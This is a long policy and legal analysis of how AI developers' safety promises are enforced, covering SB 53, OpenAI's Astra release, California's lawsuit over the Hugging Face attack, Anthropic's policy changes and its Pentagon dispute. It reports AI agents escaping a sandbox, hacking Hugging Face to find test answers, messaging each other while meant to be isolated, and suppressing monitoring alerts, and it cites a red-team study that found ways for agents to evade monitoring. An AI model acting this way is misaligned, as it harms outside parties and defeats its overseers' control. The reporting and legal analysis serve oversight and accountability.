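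SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework. OpenAI's framework says that the company currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control. If OpenAI did this for Astra, it should have published a summary; otherwise, it seems to have skipped a step that it told the public it takes. OpenAI's best answer may be that the results on destructive actions are the summary, and that it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". That might satisfy a court, but the public would learn little about the risk from loss of control, which had led OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face two months earlier.

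### Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini 3 Deep Think

xAI published its first full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. According to Gallagher, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when it has a reason to. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

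xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A company could sensibly set a different limit for coding models, but xAI apparently announced this exception only after it needed it. Gallagher also objects that the rule was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and that this risk is arguably greater for coding agents, which act on computers by themselves. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A model that lies in almost half of the test cases can pass under this rule, so it was a low bar to miss.

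California could not have fined xAI for this release, because SB 53 was not yet in force. A regulator would have had to bring a deception case and show that customers cared about the MASK limit.

The dispute with Google concerns Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason for longer before they answer. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

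Google told the Midas Project that the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so its earlier evaluations still applied. It later said it had also done "additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

The test score does not prove that the update was a different model, since the same model can score much higher if it gets more time to think. But that should not have mattered, because Google's promise depended on performance, and the score had more than doubled. If Google did the additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate, though users could not read the results when they started using the update. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept the promise without seeing what it tested and when.

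### A binding framework and a voluntary one

OpenAI and Anthropic have each separated the framework that SB 53 can enforce from a more detailed policy that they describe as voluntary. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements", while the newer document deals with specific regulatory obligations. The two differ in several ways:

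| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary policy | OpenAI's framework under SB 53 |
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| A model with the most dangerous cyber capabilities | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3, with no automatic consequence |
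| A model that could automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Specified security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Tier 2, with safeguards "as appropriate" |
| Loss of control | Covers self-improvement, and treats several related abilities as research topics | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" |

The compliance framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk than the voluntary policy. In it, OpenAI also promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable through what it calls a "holistic judgment", so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the company got it wrong. The promise to halt development, which is much easier to check, appears only in the voluntary policy.

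OpenAI has not completely separated its compliance framework from its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers of the compliance framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves a release. California could argue that this makes the appendix part of the binding framework. It could also use SB 53's ban on false statements if OpenAI misled the public about either document.

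Anthropic had made the same separation a few months earlier. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the promise to pause, as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California could fine Anthropic for not assessing a model as the compliance framework describes, but not for breaking the promise to pause.

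Companies have legitimate reasons to keep a voluntary policy separate from their legal filing. California and the EU define severe risks differently from each other and from the companies, and a policy that is also a legal filing is harder to experiment with. A company may also reasonably fear being fined over promises that go beyond the law, as shops do when their internal manuals go beyond it. But Anthropic and OpenAI have for years cited their voluntary policies as reasons to trust them with dangerous technology.

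### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which no longer promised to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety requirements. The new version relied more on disclosure, introducing regular reports on the risks from Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals that Anthropic did not treat as binding.

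Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". He was arguing that if only the most careful developer pauses, less careful ones will build the same models anyway, and the careful one will lose influence over how the technology develops. The argument has some force, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Gallagher points out that in July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not accept a long delay.

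Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting to such capabilities could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

Karnofsky's argument is better than Kaplan's because it identifies a problem with the promise to pause itself. If a company must stop when its own tests show danger, it has a reason to run weak tests or explain away the results. Dropping the promise might make the company's reports more candid, but it also removes the main consequence of a bad result, so it only helps if somebody outside the company reads the reports and can act on them. An independent tester could have addressed the same problem while keeping the promise.

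Anthropic probably broke no law by dropping the promise. It announced the change, which usually defeats a deception claim about future conduct, and SB 53 requires a justification only for changes to the compliance framework.

### OpenAI's response to a "Critical" model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced the situation that Karnofsky described. After the Hugging Face hack, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause development. In August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level for cybersecurity. It also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because the policy no longer suited the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

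OpenAI did slow down, pausing about two weeks of the training that prepares models for release and putting its largest training run on hold. It also introduced monitoring that covers every token (piece of text) a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

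In September OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating. It is hard to say whether this broke the promise to "halt further development", because the promise applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. That is much less than most readers would have expected from the word "halt", but it may have been all the policy required once the new monitoring was ready.

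OpenAI had two documents, and the one that served as its SB 53 framework when it released Astra did not include the promise to halt. So even if OpenAI had ignored that promise completely, California would have had to show that the company had misled the public or broken some other law.

### What three violations would cost

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so three violations could cost OpenAI up to $3 million. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate, $3 million is 0.015% of a year's revenue, or about 80 minutes of revenue. OpenAI's revenue has almost certainly grown since, so the penalty would now be a smaller share.

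A court could count more violations by treating each missing tier as a separate one. Three models with three categories each would make nine violations, for a maximum total penalty of $9 million. OpenAI would need to commit 1,800 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to lose 9% of its annual revenue, the share that Facebook paid in 2019.

The penalty is also small compared with the cost of some safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing power, which would add about $100 million to a hypothetical training run that used $500 million of computing power. A company that cared only about fines would save money by promising the monitoring and not doing it, even if California found out and fined it $1 million.

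Companies care about more than fines. A proven violation would embarrass OpenAI in front of customers and staff, and the families suing over deaths could try to use it as evidence that the company does not keep its word. Until a court finds a violation, though, OpenAI can call the matter a disagreement over wording.

### The pledges of November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced or proposed new limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model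 for research into more capable ones.

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic was voluntarily pausing training for six weeks. It could choose how long to pause and what work to continue, including smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The main value of the delay may therefore be what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

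Amodei made these promises in an essay, so California cannot fine Anthropic for breaking them unless the company also writes them into its compliance framework. The state could act if Amodei's statements about catastrophic risk were false or misleading, for instance if pretraining had secretly begun in December. The FTC could make a similar case under deception law, but it would have to show that the timing of a training run matters to consumers.

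Investors would have less trouble with that point. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and a delay to its next model plainly affects the value of its shares, so a false statement about the delay could lead to a suit under securities law. The 14-day wait is less likely to interest investors. Only Anthropic's staff know when they start using a model for research, so outsiders would probably learn of a breach only if a staff member reported it.

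In OpenAI's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed to other companies that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Until developers agree on a limit, OpenAI cannot break it, so the proposal is not yet a claimed duty that anyone could enforce.

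The companies also disagree about how to measure the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is about 8, and better models have lower scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, to make its model far better at hacking while leaving perplexity almost unchanged. Kaplan expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards this kind of training.

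If the companies agreed on a measure, they could put the limit in a contract and enforce it against one another. They would first have to deal with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. It would be simpler for each company to add the limit to its compliance framework. California could then enforce the limit, at least until the company amended the framework.

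### What outside reviewers can establish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was the first to propose responsible scaling policies, and it now reviews some of the claims developers make under them. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

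METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. So the conclusion may not hold for Anthropic's next, more capable models.

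During the review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, because they saw only what the company chose to include. The difference does not show that Anthropic misled anyone, since SB 53 allows developers to leave out sensitive details.

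Reviewers can be more definite about whether a particular safeguard works. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning when the tests began. According to Constantin, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory in August for all such training on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks of testing can reveal a gap like this but cannot prove that no others exist.

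METR cannot demand documents or penalise a company, and developers decide how much to show it. Its reviews so far have also assessed whether models are safe, whereas SB 53 is concerned with whether developers follow their frameworks. A developer may release a safe model after skipping a promised test, or a dangerous one after following its framework perfectly. To find a violation, a reviewer would need to compare the framework with records of what the company did for each release. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are closer to this.

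A company can easily pass an audit against its own framework if that framework is weak, so Gallagher prefers a system like financial accounting, in which an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, under which the government would set the required outcomes and license private bodies to decide how to achieve them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, by contrast sees SB 53's lack of detailed rules as arguably a strength because the technology changes so fast. An independent board might answer part of Ball's objection, since it could revise its rules faster than a legislature. But it would still need to recruit people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would supervise.

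### Whether California has acted on the alleged breaches

No authority has announced a penalty under SB 53 for any of the disputed releases. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the office served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

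According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called for tougher rules in an August post about California's law, arguing that the requirements should go beyond reporting.

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance and does not list SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's maximum, but it also lets the state ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates.

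## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack its AI agents had carried out on another business four months earlier. California appears to be the first US state to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Part of the case concerns OpenAI's public statements about its testing, so it could show whether a state can enforce safety claims under laws that are not specific to AI.

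### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI kept them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with almost no connection to the outside. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

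About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The company stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

OpenAI had some warning. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, compiled a timeline largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since May 12. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

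### The statements that California calls misleading

The state is suing both the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. In its complaint, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by assuring them that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
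- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in sandboxes secure enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
- it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

This is the state's summary of OpenAI's assurances, and a court would look at OpenAI's exact words. The claim about monitoring may be the easiest to test. OpenAI has acknowledged that the software it uses to check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain points out.

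California also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. California does not name the policies in this allegation. The Preparedness Framework may be one of them, since it covers models that OpenAI uses internally as well as those it releases. OpenAI could dispute whether a test counts as use. If a court accepted that the framework covered the tests, a policy that OpenAI calls voluntary could have legal consequences.

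According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua reported. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that most of the cases the company had identified were low-severity and had little or no impact. Outsiders cannot check this claim for the 50 or more incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and responsive.

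### Unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice needs to meet only one of these descriptions, and only one of them necessarily depends on what the company said:

| Ground | What the state must show | Whether it depends on OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | The public was likely to be deceived | Yes |
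| Unlawful practice | OpenAI broke some other law | Only if that law concerns statements |
| Unfair practice | Roughly, that the harm outweighs the benefits or the practice offends an established public policy (courts disagree about the test) | No |
| Public nuisance, under the Civil Code | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | No |

"Fraudulent" has a much broader meaning here than in ordinary fraud. The attorney general does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, that any customer believed its assurances, or that anyone lost money.

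Private plaintiffs have a harder task because, since a 2004 ballot measure, they must have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. Four non-profits face this requirement in a suit they filed four days before California's. Their suit covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

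Hacking is an obvious candidate for an "unlawful" practice. Bot Mutiny reports that another non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and that the company calls the suit completely without merit. But that law mainly covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission. OpenAI can reply that no employee chose to enter Hugging Face's servers, and courts have little experience deciding when an AI agent's actions count as its developer's.

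### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a condition or activity that interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people. Polluted rivers and blocked roads are typical examples. The state does not have to prove deception. A court can order a company to remove a danger before it injures anyone, although judges usually want good evidence that the danger is real.

California's best precedent concerns lead paint. In 2017 a state appeal court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because their businesses had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay to make older houses safe, and later settled for $305 million. OpenAI's link to the danger is more direct, because it ran the tests itself, whereas other people put the paint on the walls.

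It is less clear that the attack interfered with a public right. A break-in at one company is normally a private wrong, but California argues that the danger extends to anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). It also cites similar attacks discovered later, including unauthorised access to a foreign government's health databases.

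Some courts have resisted this use of nuisance law. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law should not be used to regulate products. But a New Mexico judge recently found Meta's platforms to be a nuisance.

### What California wants from the court

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance, return any money it obtained improperly, and give up its profits from the practices. Those profits would be difficult to calculate because OpenAI earned nothing from the attack and sells models that it developed in many different ways.

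*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that each defendant could also have to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But a deception claim concerns statements, so a court could instead count every misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

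The injunction would probably matter more than the money. If it included OpenAI's testing rules, the company could no longer change them by publishing a new version of a policy. A company that intentionally violates an injunction under this law can owe up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately, and a judge can also hold it in contempt.

### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

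SB 53 was already in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control must cause death or injury to meet that threshold, and the attack had caused neither.

KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less certain, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

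The reporting gap only partly explains the choice of law, because SB 53 also penalises developers that break their frameworks or make false statements about catastrophic risk. Either claim would have been difficult. OpenAI's compliance framework applies largely to models it deploys outside the company, according to Not For Private Gain, but the escaped models included one OpenAI had not released. To claim a false statement, California would have had to connect an assurance about sandboxes to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

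SB 53 also allows only civil penalties. The older laws let the state ask for changes to OpenAI's testing, and they cover harm of any size.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was arguing that Governor Newsom had been wrong to veto his stricter bill and sign the narrower one, Pho reports. OpenAI also wants a broader law, and in August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation and to adopt stronger cybersecurity, according to Fortune. OpenAI could argue that this request shows it had no such legal duty in July, though California could reply that the company plainly understood the danger.

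### OpenAI's likely defences

OpenAI had not responded in court by mid-November, and no judge had ruled on the claims. Its public statements and earlier cases suggest three main defences.

OpenAI can argue that its assurances described what it was trying to achieve. Nobody can prove "robust" false the way they can a stated price, and the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Grindr's statement about a "safe and secure environment" because it was too general. This argument should work for the vaguest statements, but it would not protect a statement that OpenAI monitored these tests, if it made one. The company may say that it was describing the agents its staff use in their work and never promised to monitor every experiment. The state would then have to show that an ordinary reader would have understood the statement more broadly.

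OpenAI also says that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported similar attacks by their own models. The argument helps OpenAI against the claims of unfairness and nuisance, because a court deciding them has to consider what OpenAI could reasonably have done. But an entire industry can be careless, as Judge Hand held of the tugboats without radios. Other companies' experience also made the danger easier to foresee. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had broken out of an isolated system in April, after a researcher challenged it to. And competitors' accidents would not excuse OpenAI if it misled the public about its own monitoring.

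The third defence is that OpenAI disclosed the attack and improved its safeguards. According to Smalley, it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. It also introduced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. These steps could persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary, though they cannot make an earlier statement true. California will point to the undisclosed incidents and to OpenAI's own October report, described by Boone, that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts.

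OpenAI can reasonably complain that the lawsuit discourages disclosure, since much of the evidence against it comes from its own disclosures and a developer that had published less would have been harder to sue. A court could reduce this problem by treating voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce penalties. It could hardly treat disclosure as a complete defence, because a company could then mislead people and escape liability by confessing after something went wrong.

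### What would make the case a precedent on safety promises

California could win without setting much of a precedent on safety promises. If it wins only on nuisance or unfairness, other developers would learn that dangerous testing can be illegal, whatever they have said about it. To set a precedent on promises, a court would have to find that OpenAI's assurances were specific enough to be false, were misleading when OpenAI made them, and would matter to reasonable customers.

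A court would also have to treat statements about a company's internal testing as marketing. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) helps the state. Nike had defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories in press releases and letters, and an activist sued under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that the statements were false. California's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they were commercial speech, which has less protection under the First Amendment. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Its statements, like OpenAI's, concerned how the company made its products rather than the products themselves. OpenAI could answer that some of its publications are contributions to research or public debate, and the court's narrow majority suggests the boundary is uncertain.

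A trial judge's decision would not bind other California courts. Only a published appellate decision would, and that could take years. A settlement would bind OpenAI but leave the legal questions open, as most of the FTC's privacy settlements did.

### OpenAI's 2025 commitments to California and Delaware

OpenAI had already made promises about safety to the same attorney general. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

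In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The non-profit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must report publicly each year on progress towards its mission, and the non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. One of Delaware's conditions is that, within a year, the non-profit must have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

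These promises are much firmer than a safety framework. OpenAI received something in return, and neither side can end California's agreement without the other's written consent. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where California has now sued. But the agreement sets no penalties and gives the public no right to enforce it.

The evidence on compliance is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice without meeting resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. But Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff, and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier sandbox failures. As of September, Kolter was still the only director who sat solely on the non-profit's board, and the deadline for adding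 a second was about a month away.

Neither attorney general has announced a penalty or court action for a breach of these commitments. California brought its November suit under its general laws rather than under its agreement, which permitted the suit by reserving the attorney general's other rights. One likely reason is that the agreement mainly governs who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. To prove a breach over the July tests, California would need evidence that directors had put profit first or bypassed the committee. The agreement's promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks" is so broad that almost any safety work would satisfy it.

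### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, alleging that it had broken an older promise to operate as a non-profit for the benefit of humanity. He co-founded the company and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's non-profit up to $150 billion, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to be removed, and the for-profit business to be dismantled (Michigan Public, 2026).

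Musk's right to enforce the promise was in dispute. A charity's donors generally cannot sue over how it uses their money unless they attached conditions to the gift, because that job belongs to the attorney general. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Musk's suit also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who asked the court to dismiss him from the case (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). Bonta negotiated his own agreement with OpenAI later that year.

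On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims (Fortune (2026)), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be filed within three years. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he had not known of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, according to the Daily Journal. OpenAI replied that he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. The jury's finding suggests that anyone who wants to enforce a promise that a company abandons in stages may be too late if they wait until the breach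 is beyond doubt.

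## Government purchasing: Anthropic's usage restrictions and the Pentagon

California had to negotiate with OpenAI, and later sue it, over the company's safety promises. A government can also enforce such promises as a customer, or use its buying power to press a company to drop them. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military contracts after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the armed forces could use its Claude models.

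### How a promise becomes a contract term

An agency that wants to rely on a company's published policy can copy it into the contract and ask an executive to sign a statement that the company complies. If the company breaks those terms, the agency can end the contract. If the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement to get paid, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act. The company can then owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. Employees can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

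The Pentagon already does this for cyber security. Its standard clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors that handle sensitive military information to follow a federal standard with 110 security requirements, and a related clause requires them to submit a score for how well they comply. Georgia Tech submitted a score of 98 in 2020. The Justice Department alleged that this score described a "fictitious" computing environment, and that a laboratory doing military research had not been running antivirus software. Two members of the university's cyber security staff had brought the case. Georgia Tech said the research involved no confidential information, and its research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025 without admitting liability.

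An agency could treat a developer's safety framework in the same way. Suppose a developer with a $200 million contract certifies that it ran every test in its framework when it had skipped some. If the missing tests made the service worth 5% less to the government, the government would lose $10 million and the company could owe three times that, or $30 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

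The government would have to prove that the false statement was material to its decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if an agency keeps paying a company it knows has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence the requirement was not material. So an agency that copied a framework into its contract and then ignored reports of skipped tests would have a weak case.

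### The two restrictions

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its usage policy still "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

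Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human involvement. It objected to mass surveillance partly because the law did not yet account for what AI can do. The government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, for example, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

The restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not read the Department's prompts, so it might never have found out if the Department had broken the policy. It also could not change or switch off a model it had delivered.

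### The ultimatum and the ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". The Pentagon used its buying power to get Anthropic to give up most of them before the dispute became public, but Anthropic kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept that language. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger,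 while the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Department then told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

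The government did not behave as though it thought Anthropic was a saboteur. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about new contract language to say "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

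### What competing developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days before OpenAI announced its own deal on February 27. The excerpts OpenAI published allow the Department to use its models "for all lawful purposes". They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also kept the right to run its own safety software.

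In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". That seems too harsh. OpenAI says its contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood when it signed, so the Department could not loosen the contract by changing its policies. But the weapons clause mostly repeats existing rules, while Anthropic's restriction would have applied even where those rules allowed a weapon to attack without human approval.

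### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because one of the two statutes sends all challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued the first ruling on the merits on August 27, largely in Anthropic's favour. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

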